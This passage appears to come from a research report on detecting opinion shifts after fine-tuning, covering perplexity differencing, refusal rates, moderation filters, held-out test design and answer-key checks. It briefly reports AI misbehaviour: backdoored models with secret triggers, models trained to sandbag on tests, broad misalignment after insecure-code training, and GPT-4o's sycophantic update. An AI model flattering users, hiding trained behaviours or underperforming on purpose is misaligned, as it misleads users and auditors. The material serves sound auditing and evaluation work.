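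A few stylistic words can easily affect mean loss more than the words that express opinions. In the worked example, suppose that 5% of the tokens are stylistic and each loses a third of its probability. Mean loss then rises by about 0.020 and perplexity by 2%, roughly seven times the effect of the 200 stance-bearing tokens. A tester who sees only mean loss or perplexity can't tell which words caused the increase.

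Perplexity can rise even if the model's first choice stays the same at every step. Veličković and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a model always chooses between two options, gives its preferred one the same probability $c$ each time, and is right in a share $a$ of cases. Its mean loss is

$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.8$, perplexity is 1.65. If fine-tuning raises $c$ to 0.95 without changing any of the model's choices, perplexity rises to 1.90, because the loss increases more on the cases the model gets wrong than it falls on the cases it gets right. A general increase in confidence can therefore be mistaken for damage to the model or a change in its opinions.

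Measured perplexity also depends on how the text is split. A model with room for 2,048 tokens can't process a 4,500-token document at once, so the software has to cut it into pieces. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes how the first tokens of each piece are harder to predict because little or no text comes before them. Letting the pieces overlap reduces this problem and usually lowers the same model's measured perplexity. Figures from before and after fine-tuning are comparable only if the tester split the text the same way both times.

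### Counting only the tokens that matter

Fang and colleagues ran into the averaging problem while testing whether models could use information from far back in a long document. In one of their tests, the model has to retrieve a number from a particular line of a long list. Most of the answer is a stock phrase introducing the number, and a model could predict that phrase without using the document. Perplexity on the number closely tracked the model's accuracy, while perplexity on the surrounding words had almost no relation to it.

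The important tokens in natural text aren't marked, so Fang and colleagues identified them by experiment. They calculated each token's probability twice, once given all the preceding text and once given only a short stretch of it, and kept the tokens that the longer context made much easier to predict. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended heavily on the longer context. Perplexity on the selected tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a benchmark of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later used the same measure to compare 109 training runs.

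The equivalent for opinions would be perplexity on only the tokens that express a stance, which quadrupled in the worked example. Shortening the context won't locate those tokens, but a tester could write pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that decides the stance, such as "courts should send fewer people to prison" and "courts should send more people to prison", and see which one the model predicts better.

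Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, examined pairs of this kind, though for grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes rather than politics. In one pair, one sentence says that the rich are ignorant about handling money, and the other says the same of the poor. The researchers measured how much of the perplexity gap between two versions came from the words that differed. Those words accounted for at most half of the gap for stereotypes and for two kinds of grammatical error, but sometimes for all of it in ambiguous sentences. In the stereotype pairs, even the full stops contributed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since changing "rich" to "poor" alters what a reader would expect from the rest of the sentence, but it means a tester can't assume that the whole gap reflects a preference for one claim over the other.

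Comparing the gap before and after fine-tuning cancels out anything that contributes to it equally both times. For a question with a few possible answers, though, listing the answers and reading the probability of each is simpler.

Averaging also hides changes when testers score behaviour instead of text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a preliminary run with questions on seven kinds of safety-related behaviour. The overall score did not change, but scores shifted clearly on two of the seven: seeking extra resources and accepting human oversight. Picking out the largest changes after seeing the results makes false positives more likely, so Kaplan wrote new questions for both behaviours. On these questions, training on harmful advice again made the models more self-interested.

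### Perplexity differencing

None of this makes perplexity useless for finding out what fine-tuning has done. In 2026 Mohammad Abu Baker, Luca Baroni and Daniel Wilhelm used it to uncover trained behaviours without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method, perplexity differencing, sorts individual pieces of text by how differently two models predict them:

1. The tester takes about 10,000 openings, each only three tokens long, from general collections of web text, computer code and the like.
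2. The fine-tuned model continues each opening with its greedy answer, up to 100 tokens. The opening can stand alone as raw text or serve as the start of a reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. The tester calculates the perplexity of each completion $y$ under the fine-tuned model $M_1$ and under a reference model $M_R$, ideally the starting model, and takes the difference:

$$D(y) = \mathrm{PPL}_{M_R}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(y)$$

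4. The tester sorts the completions from the largest difference to the smallest and reads the first hundred or so. These are texts that come easily to the fine-tuned model and that the reference model finds unlikely.

Abu Baker and colleagues tried this on 76 models, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, that researchers had trained to have a known bad behaviour. Some had secret triggers, and others had learned false facts or unsafe habits. For the vast majority, the top-ranked completions revealed the behaviour. On AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, an AI agent that could read the ranked completions identified the behaviour in 73% of cases on average. They improved the agent's results more than any other tool on the benchmark had. A reference model from an unrelated family worked nearly as well as the starting model, so auditors who can't get the starting model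 can still use the method.

The lists contained more than repeated training data. Some of the 76 models had been fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples and had then begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Completions showing this wider misbehaviour were also concentrated near the top of the lists, even though the fine-tuning data contained nothing like them. This is close to what someone needs when testing whether fine-tuning on one topic has changed a model's opinions on others.

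The method has also revealed political positions, though only in one comparison. When Abu Baker and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base model, many of the top completions had a Chinese legal or political slant. For example, one completion of an opening about imperialism stated China's commitment to peaceful development. The researchers did not see this slant in the other Qwen models they tested.

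Ranking completions by the difference in their perplexity under the original and fine-tuned models can reveal changes that an average misses. An ordinary perplexity test uses passages written by somebody else, which may never touch on the changed behaviour, whereas these completions come from the fine-tuned model and contain whatever it now tends to produce. Scoring the same completion with both models also helps to separate changed behaviour from difficult text, because a passage that is hard for any language model to predict will usually have a high perplexity under both. Sorting then puts the few large differences first, while averaging would mix them with thousands of small ones.

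For example, suppose we compare the two models' mean loss on each of 10,000 completions. On 9,950 ordinary completions, the gap between the models varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 50 express a trained behaviour and have a gap of about 1.0. The average gap over all the completions is only 0.005, which is too small to prompt an investigation. But the largest gap among the ordinary completions would be around 0.4, so sorting the completions by gap would put the other 50 at the top.

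The failures matter more to anyone studying opinions. Researchers had trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests. The ranking did not reveal this, and in one case it turned up an unrelated habit of using double negatives. Another model assumed that its user was a woman, but none of its top 100 completions clearly showed this, and only a few in the top 200 did. Another had acquired a preference for cats from training data that didn't openly express it. It mentioned cats about as often as an ordinary model would, and only one completion, in one configuration of the test, revealed the preference, by describing Qwen as designed to reflect the "personality and interests of cats".

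A mild change of opinion probably resembles the cat preference more than the secret trigger. Each completion's perplexity is an average over up to 100 tokens, so averaging can hide a change in a few tokens here too. If the probability of a single stance-bearing token rises from 0.2 under the starting model to 0.8 under the fine-tuned one, the gap for a 100-token completion is 0.014, far too small to stand out in the invented example. If the new opinion changes twenty tokens by that much, the gap is 0.28, and the completion would rank just below some thirty ordinary ones. A three-token opening from a web page or a Python file will also rarely lead a model to discuss prison sentences, and an opinion that the model never expresses in its completions can't appear in the list.

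Abu Baker and colleagues suggest extending the method by having the starting model write the completions, then ranking them by how unlikely they have become under the fine-tuned model. This might help a little by revealing views that a model no longer expresses, such as the accounting assistant's earlier recommendation of community sentences. But it would work only if the starting model wrote about the subject unprompted, so a company worried about criminal justice would do better to ask about it directly.

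## Why refusal rates, safety filters and capability scores can miss the change

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a company often checks how many harmful requests it refuses, runs the training data through a moderation filter and repeats a mathematics or coding test. These checks find real problems, but none of them measures the model's opinions on topics such as prison sentences. Refusals also make opinions harder to measure, because a model that has only become more willing to answer can look as if its views have changed.

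### Separating willingness from opinion

A tester asks a model many times whether courts should send fewer people to prison for non-violent offences, and counts the replies in favour. Let $r$ be the refusal rate on this question and $a$ the share of supporting replies among the answers given. The share of all replies that support the proposal is

$$S = (1 - r)\,a$$

The table starts with a model that refuses 40% of the time and gives three changes that fine-tuning could make.

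| | Refusal rate | Support among answers | Supporting share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40% | 70% | 42% |
| Only the opinion changes | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Only willingness changes | 10% | 70% | 63% |
| Both change | 10% | 47% | 42% |

A model can refuse 40% of prompts both before and after fine-tuning while support among its answers falls from 70% to 30%. If every answer takes a side, the model has reversed its usual position, but a tester who tracked only refusals would see no change.

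When refusals fall from 40% to 10% and support for shorter prison sentences stays at 70% of answers, the supporting share of all replies rises from 42% to 63%. The opposing share also rises, from 18% to 27%, so the balance between the two sides is unchanged, even though the rise in support looks like a large shift in opinion. In the last row, the model has become more willing to answer but less supportive, and the two changes cancel out in the supporting share of all replies.

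The change in $S$ splits exactly into a part due to opinion and a part due to willingness:

$$\Delta S = (1-\bar r)\,\Delta a - \bar a\,\Delta r$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar a$ are each the average of the values before and after fine-tuning. In the last row, opinion contributes −17.5 percentage points and willingness +17.5.

The share of answers that take the supporting side can also mislead if the model starts answering questions it used to refuse. For example, a starting model might answer 60 of 100 questions and take the supporting side in 42 of those answers, or 70%. The fine-tuned model gives the same 60 answers and answers 30 more questions, taking the supporting side on 12 of them. The share is now 54 out of 90, or 60%, although no earlier answer has changed. Comparing the models only on questions that both answer removes this effect, but it leaves out the new answers, which customers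 will also read.

Replies that discuss both sides and reach no verdict need their own category. Otherwise, a fall in support from 70% to 30% could mean that the model now usually opposes the proposal, or only that it more often reaches no verdict.

### Bias that abstention hides

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) reports the same problem with social stereotypes. It compares 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on two sets of questions, BBQ and UnQover. Each BBQ question describes a situation involving two people and offers three answers, including "unknown", which is correct when the text doesn't contain enough information to pick either person. UnQover also asks questions that the text can't settle, but it offers only the two people as answers.

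Twelve of the comparisons were between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which developers had trained further to follow instructions as an assistant. For each pair, Jeong and colleagues took the ambiguous questions on which the base model had picked a person, and calculated how many of those answers became "unknown" after tuning:

$$F = \frac{n_{\text{person}\,\to\,\text{unknown}}}{n_{\text{person}}}$$

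This flip rate was above 50% in some Gemma models. Stereotyped preferences reappeared on UnQover, where models could not answer "unknown", especially in the smaller models. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" on BBQ but favoured women on UnQover. Jeong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain and leaves most of the underlying bias in place.

The standard bias score for ambiguous BBQ questions has the same form as the equation for $S$. It multiplies the share of questions to which the model gives a definite answer by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. A model with a strong lean of 0.6 that gives definite answers to only 5% of the questions scores 0.03, which is almost neutral.

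When a model answers "unknown" more often, its remaining answers can also become more biased. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B replaced many of its answers with "unknown", but its average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale where 100 is fully stereotyped. It had replaced more of the answers that went against the stereotype than of those that followed it.

The conclusion about abstention fits some models better than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average bias score on questions that the text answers fell from 31.4 to 4.8. That score leaves out "unknown" answers, so more abstention would lower it only if the answers that became "unknown" were mostly stereotyped. Some of the fall may have come from the model reading the text more accurately. Forced choice has its own limitation, because it can turn a slight preference into a consistent pick that the model would never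 volunteer. The study gives only an indirect reason to worry about political stances, because it tested stereotypes and a much heavier kind of training than fine-tuning on a few hundred answers about cash flow.

### Tests with harmful requests

The refusal tests that developers run before release usually consist of requests for help with crime, violence or abuse. A model can keep refusing all of these while its answers to ordinary questions change.

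Wu and colleagues gave three of their models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The trained beliefs had spread in all three models, but refusal rates were between 94% and 100% in every condition, including the untrained models, the copies trained on each of the six beliefs and the copies trained on neutral replies.

In the refusal test, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful assistant, while in the main belief test they told it that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. This difference in instructions doesn't fully explain the shift in beliefs, because between 44% and 88% of the shift remained when they repeated the belief test with the assistant instruction and with no instruction.

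A broader safety test would have missed the beliefs too. Wu and colleagues asked the models eight open questions that other researchers had used to detect malicious or otherwise misaligned answers. At most 0.1% of the belief-trained models' answers were misaligned, compared with 9% to 17% for models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports.

Refusal rates also failed to reflect a change unrelated to the six beliefs. When users described being in distress, the copies trained on neutral replies were less likely than the untrained models to suggest seeking help. The difference was 33 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 23 in Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training the model to speak as a person.

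The eight open questions come from *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more serious case. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user then gave malicious or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared them with jailbroken models, which had learned from their training data to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models refused such requests far more often than the jailbroken ones, but they also gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions much more often. The insecure-code models would have seemed safer if the researchers had measured only refusals.

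### Moderation filters

Companies that offer fine-tuning may run a moderation filter on a customer's training file to check for prohibited content, such as threats, hatred or instructions for making weapons. The filter would not flag an answer recommending a tax on consumption, even if the file contained 200 such answers. Each answer is acceptable by itself, and the model changes because so many of them lean the same way.

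Every dataset that Graham and colleagues used passed OpenAI's screening for fine-tuning data, including their deliberately false food-safety answers, one of which contains advice to trust the senses over thermometers. The researchers also ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on the think-tank pages and removed the 4 rows out of 263 that it flagged or scored above a low threshold.

Training on the filtered pages raised the share of the model's replies to provocative questions that a judge model rated as highly extreme. That share rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning pages and to 5.1% with the left-leaning ones. Like the earlier extremity scores, these figures overstate how often the model endorsed a bigoted claim, but they show that removing prohibited content from the training file doesn't keep it out of the model's answers.

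Filtering the model's replies would catch some of the worst ones, but a reply that calmly recommends longer prison terms breaks no rule. Filters can react to overtly political text. While testing a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) received a warning from OpenAI that their account had generated text for political campaigning. They traced the warning, almost certainly correctly, to ten test prompts that asked the model to promote political beliefs. A customer who asks the accounting assistant for its view on sentencing would probably not trigger such a warning.

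### Capability scores

Developers also repeat capability tests after fine-tuning to check that the model can still do useful work. Graham and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. All but one of their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 scored within one percentage point of the original. The exception, which was trained on false food-safety answers, scored 16.2 points lower.

The right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on opinions about criminal justice, so two copies of a model can get the same score on a mathematics test and still give different answers about prisons. The unchanged scores are useful mainly as further evidence that the shifts in opinion didn't come from general damage to the model.

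The large drop would probably have prompted an investigation, but a milder version of the same problem would not. The copy trained on accurate food-safety answers written in the style of a wellness magazine kept its mathematics score. But its average score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, where 1 means full pushback, on 40 messages from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy.

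On those same messages, the copies trained on right-leaning and left-leaning economics both improved to 0.82, although their political answers had moved in opposite directions. A tester relying on this score would have concluded that both were slightly safer than the original. But the score of the copy trained on right-leaning business advice fell to 0.51, while that of the copy trained on left-leaning business advice hardly changed. The test picks up some side effects of political data, but a tester can't use it to determine which way the model's politics have moved.

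Capability tests can also miss a change in whether a model uses what it knows. The copies that Wu and colleagues trained on "incapable" chose "I don't know" far more often than the "capable" copies. Without that option, their scores differed by about two points at most. An ordinary multiple-choice test, which doesn't offer "I don't know", would therefore miss the change. A test that counted "I don't know" as wrong would wrongly suggest that the "incapable" copies had lost knowledge.

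### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company's checks missed the change.

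The update did well in the company's offline evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

The warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model. Some of them reported that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to weigh these impressions against the good test results, and it released the update because users had responded well.

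The A/B test was misleading here. OpenAI believes the cause was partly a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Users' approval in the A/B test also counted in favour of release, so the test was likely to reward the same behaviour that training had strengthened.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

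OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also consider blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and publish known limitations with smaller updates.

Sycophancy differs from a stance on prisons, because a sycophantic model will take whichever side the user does. The update also combined several changes to training, whereas the accounting company used one narrow dataset. But the company could easily make the same mistake, because if customers are happy with the advice on cash flow, it will learn little from their ratings about the assistant's views on sentencing.

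### What refusal tests do detect

Refusal tests are still worth running, because ordinary fine-tuning can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general collections of questions and answers, each with about 14,600 examples and no safety-related questions. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Both models complied substantially more often after training on either collection.

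When the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. This suggests that new content or a new format caused most of the earlier increase, rather than the training process itself. Language also matters. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data in nine languages increased compliance with unsafe prompts up to fourfold in some settings.

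These results don't necessarily contradict the steady refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found, because they trained on far fewer examples and SORRY-Bench includes milder requests, such as those for medical or legal advice that a model may not be qualified to give. Closed models can behave differently. GPT-4o mini complied less often after fine-tuning on the same data, which Fraser and colleagues took as a sign that OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

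The size of the effect is hard to measure. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their random training seed complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. A company that trains one copy and sees a change of a few points can't tell whether the dataset or the seed caused it.

In a follow-up with four small models, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that safety results also depend on the choice of judge and benchmark. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics problems looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. In the smallest model, compliance tended to rise during training on general instructions while the share of replies rated harmful fell.

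A safety classifier can mistake meaningless replies for harmful ones. After a Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe rose from 27% to 49%. Some of this increase was an error, because models trained this way often replied to safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the replies alongside any safety score, since an unusually high value can show that the model has stopped writing coherent text.

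Even a correct count of refusals leaves out what the model wrote when it complied. One SORRY-Bench prompt asks for insults to use on a mother-in-law who voted for Biden. The fine-tuned Mistral model wrote a list of insults, while the fine-tuned Llama model only predicted that the economy would be a disaster. The benchmark counted both replies as compliance.

The fall in refusals matters when measuring opinions because, if the accounting assistant also becomes more willing to answer political questions, the share of replies supporting shorter sentences could rise without any change of opinion, as in the example where it went from 42% to 63%. The company should therefore count refusals on the held-out questions, since a rate measured on harmful requests can't be used in the equation for $S$.

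## Choosing test questions that the training data did not cover

The company with the accounting assistant wants to know whether training on pricing and cash flow has changed the model's stance on criminal justice. It needs questions that the training answers didn't cover and a record of which side each answer supports. A careless question set can make the model's opinions appear to have changed when they haven't, for example if some questions repeat phrases from the training file, or if the fine-tuned model has only started to pick the first option more often.

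### Topics at several distances

Nobody can predict how far a change will spread, so it makes sense to ask about topics that range from closely to distantly related to the training data. Graham and colleagues chose their categories this way. The table gives the shifts for the two copies of GPT-4.1 that they trained on academic economics answers. Negative numbers again mean a move to the right.

| Questions | Examples | Right-trained copy | Left-trained copy |
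|---|---|---|---|
| Trained topic | New economics questions | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| Other ideological topics | Criminal justice, the environment | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Everyday preferences | Shopping, food, technology habits | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Negative control | Hobbies, games, practical skills | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The questions in the first row check that training worked. Without them, a tester who found no change on crime couldn't tell whether the effect had failed to spread or the model had learned nothing. The copy trained on a snobbish love of classical music passed this check, with a shift of −0.18 on new music questions. Its average shift over the ten ideological categories was about −0.03, partly because leftward shifts in some categories offset rightward shifts in others.

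The shifts in the table are smaller for topics less related to the training topic, but a tester can misjudge how closely topics are related. The copy trained on accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine became more credulous by 0.48 on health questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved by 0.24 on general science and 0.53 on architecture and design. Testing only the subjects closest to food safety would have missed the largest change.

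The last row is a negative control, a set of questions with no ideological content (the neutral control, by contrast, is a model). A large shift on these questions would suggest that training had changed something more general, such as the model's tone. But questions that are neutral on one scale may not be neutral on another. For example, a model can easily praise jigsaw puzzles with or without evidence, even though it is hard to give a left-wing opinion of them. When Graham and colleagues scored replies to the same 46 control questions for credulity, the average moved by −0.27 after training on scientific food-safety answers and by +0.59 after training on false ones.

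How closely two topics are related may predict whether opinion changes spread between them better than a general sense of how far apart they are. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to match the range of answers that Americans gave to survey questions on one topic, then tested it on seven others. Training on almost any topic brought the model's answers on the others closer to the public's. The gains were largest between topics with an obvious connection, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions.

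This change is in how well a model matches a population, which isn't the same as a move to the left or right. Some of it may also have come from less lopsided probabilities. In a related test, Jo cut the untrained model's average distance from the survey answers from 0.22 to 0.17 just by changing the temperature. Still, the result is a good reason to include topics where people's opinions tend to correlate with their opinions on the trained topic, as well as topics with no known link to it.

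When a company tries to correct a model, testing it on questions close to the training data can give false reassurance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. If the accounting company trained its assistant on balanced answers about sentencing, a good result on further sentencing questions would be weak evidence about the assistant's stance on policing or bail.

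### Searching for overlap

A topic label doesn't prove that a question is held out. Some of the religion questions in the survey data that Jo used also concern politics or gender, and an answer about staffing costs might discuss hiring people with criminal records. Graham and colleagues read every training answer and ran a keyword filter to keep each dataset to its subject. A tester can then compare the training data with the test questions and their answer options, looking for looser resemblance at each step:

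1. Search for test items that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Search for shared sequences of five words. This catches light rewording, but it also catches stock phrases.
3. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$, which is 1 when two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction.
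4. Remove the test items closest to the training data and calculate the shift again.

Wu and colleagues did all of this in their experiment on beliefs about the self. They found no verbatim matches, but 1.7% of the 576 test replies shared a five-word sequence with the training text. The embeddings showed more overlap, with 17 of the 96 test situations having a similarity of at least 0.80 to a training situation and seven of those reaching 0.90. In the six models they re-analysed, the original shifts were 14 to 24 percentage points, and removing the closest situations, the closest replies or both changed the estimated shift by at most 2.2 points.

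They also checked whether the shift came mainly from items where the reply matching the trained belief resembled the training text more than its five rivals did. They calculated this difference in resemblance for each item. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 39 points in the third of items with the largest difference and 15 points in the third with the smallest. Replies in the 15-point group can still closely resemble the training text if their rivals resemble it just as closely.

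The advantage explained only 6.5% of the variation in how far the matching replies moved, so resemblance can't account for most of the shift. It is harder to say how much of the gap between 39 and 15 is an artefact, because a reply that expresses the trained belief will resemble other text written from that belief. Removing every similar item could therefore also remove some of the real effect.

These searches require the training file. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can write questions on remote topics but can't prove that the training data didn't cover them.

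### Checking the answer key

An answer key records which side each answer supports. Suppose the key is backwards for a share $e$ of two-sided questions, and the model's answers to those questions move as much as the rest. The measured shift is then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2e)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With 8% of the keys backwards, a true shift of 0.20 would come out as about 0.17.

In the key that Graham and colleagues used, a taste for country music counts as right-leaning, so the key needed checking. In the blind sorting test described earlier, six language models labelled 200 music answers and 318 answer options as left or right. Their labels matched the key in 92% of 3,107 judgements, and each model matched it at least 87% of the time.

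Forcing the judges to choose hid some of their uncertainty, though. When the same judges could give graded scores, they often rated the music answers neutral, although they rated only 6% of answer options neutral overall. All six judges are also language models, so they may share stereotypes with the model under test, and human raters might sort the items differently.

Wu and colleagues had nine clinicians, who couldn't see the key, assign each of the 576 replies to one of the six beliefs. On average, the clinicians chose the intended belief for 79.5% of replies, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Individual raters ranged from 66% to 98%. Nearly all their errors confused one kind of belief with another, such as being worthless with being unlovable. Only 0.9% of judgements confused a belief with its direct opposite. The key is therefore more trustworthy for telling "incapable" from "capable"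 than for telling all six beliefs apart.

Most of the clinicians agreed with the key on 539 of the 576 replies. A tester could rewrite or drop the other 37, but should do so before scoring any model, because afterwards it is too easy to keep the items whose scores changed. When Wu and colleagues shortened the questionnaire for a study of people, they selected items by the clinicians' accuracy and ignored the models' scores.

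Even with a correct answer key, a test can mislead if one side's answers are more attractive for reasons other than their politics, such as a calmer tone. In the 159 forced-choice questions written by Graham and colleagues, left and right options both average 11 words. Two judge models rated each option for extremity, emotional intensity and assertiveness, and their ratings showed no overall difference between the sides. In 38 pairs, however, the two options differed by more than 40 points out of 100 on at least one of these ratings. Leaving those pairs out changed the gap between the right-trained and left-trained copies only from 0.43 to 0.44.

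### Paraphrases and reversed statements

A language model's answer to a question can depend on the wording. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) had a language model write 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase by hand. Five models, all now old, had to answer "yes", "no" or "neither" at a temperature of 0. For each question, the researchers measured the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer. This share averaged about 90% in the three most consistent models.

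It is hard to paraphrase a question without changing its meaning. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's example, the original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who favours generous grants for poorer students could answer no to the original and yes to the paraphrase without contradicting themselves.

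High consistency isn't always a good sign. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also gave most paraphrases the same answer as the original questions. But after correcting for chance, the agreement between each model's answers to originals and paraphrases was only about 0.31, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three models. A model that answered yes to nearly everything would produce this pattern, and testing more paraphrases would not reveal that bias.

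Reversed statements would. Take this pair:

- Courts should send fewer people to prison for non-violent offences.
- Courts should send at least as many people to prison for non-violent offences as they do now.

Just replacing "fewer" with "more" would not give an exact reversal, because a model that favours the present number could disagree with both statements. Let $a_+$ be the share of the model's answers that agree with the first statement and $a_-$ the share that agree with its reversal. If a habit of agreeing adds the same amount $b$ to both, the model's support $s$ for sending fewer people to prison is

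$$s = \frac{1 + a_+ - a_-}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a_+ + a_- - 1}{2}$$

The table gives an invented starting model and two ways it could change.

| | Agrees with statement | Agrees with reversal | Support, $s$ | Habit, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| Only the habit changes | 85% | 45% | 70% | 15 points |
| Habit and opinion change | 70% | 60% | 55% | 15 points |

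A tester who used only the first statement would report a 15-point rise in support in the second row, where the opinion hasn't changed, and would miss the 15-point fall in the third. The correction is rough when agreement is close to 0% or 100%, because the habit can then add little.

### The order of the options

Models can also pick an option because it comes first. In Graham and colleagues' question set, the right-coded option was always option A, so they ran every question again with the order swapped. The starting model picked the left-coded option 61% of the time when it came second and 78% when it came first. For the copy trained on right-leaning economics, the figures were 23% and 62%.

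Fine-tuning more than doubled the effect of option order, so subtracting the score before fine-tuning from the score after it doesn't cancel that effect. The shift to the right was 0.38 with the right-coded option always first, but 0.27 when averaged over both orders. The copy trained on balanced economics shifted by only −0.01 in the original order, but its average over both orders fell by 0.10. Asking every question in both orders doubles the number of runs, but it is worth doing to remove errors of this size.

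### Ready-made question banks

Many testers use existing questionnaires, which save work and allow comparison with other studies. OpinionQA contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, along with real people's answers. Testers can therefore compare a model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans without a judge model. Graham and colleagues scored models by subtracting closeness to Republicans from closeness to Democrats. The starting model scored +0.047, the copy trained toward the right on economics scored +0.008, and the copy trained toward the left scored +0.072.

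These numbers look small partly because the average includes many questions on which the copies hardly differed. On a 2020 survey about guns, the left-trained copy scored +0.21 and the right-trained copy −0.03, while on race in America both were close to zero. The right-trained copy had also moved closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats, which could mean that it hedged more rather than changed sides.

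The questions in OpinionQA are American, and some date from 2017. They may overlap with training data, since Chen and colleagues also built their partisan dataset from Pew questions. Anyone testing a model trained on that dataset would first have to search OpinionQA for matches.

The Political Compass Test, which Chen and colleagues also used, offers four levels of agreement and no neutral option. It converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian), using a formula that its publisher keeps private. GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 on the economic scale. After Graham and colleagues trained it on left-leaning economics, it scored −10.00, so the test could not have shown any further move to the left. The copy trained on balanced economics scored −3.50, which is to the right of the −4.00 scored by the copy trained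 on right-leaning economics. Because all these copies were trained on economics, the economic score partly tests the trained topic, and only the social score comes close to testing an untrained one.

Voting-advice questionnaires compare a respondent's answers with the published positions of political parties. The German government's Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 election has 38 statements, and respondents can agree, disagree or stay neutral. The starting model agreed most with the Greens, at 86%. The right-trained economics copy still agreed most with the Greens, but at 75%, while its agreement with the pro-market Free Democrats rose from 49% to 63%. Recording only the closest party would have hidden this shift. The questionnaire helps check whether a shift goes beyond American party politics, but it covers only one country and one election. A tester also needs to separate the statements on taxes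 and wages from the rest before calling any held out.

### Political Compass shifts after neutral training

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic doubt about that test. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four pairs of datasets. Each pair had a neutral dataset, such as film reviews, and a political one, such as news articles. They then gave every model the test with ten instructions and eight combinations of sampling settings.

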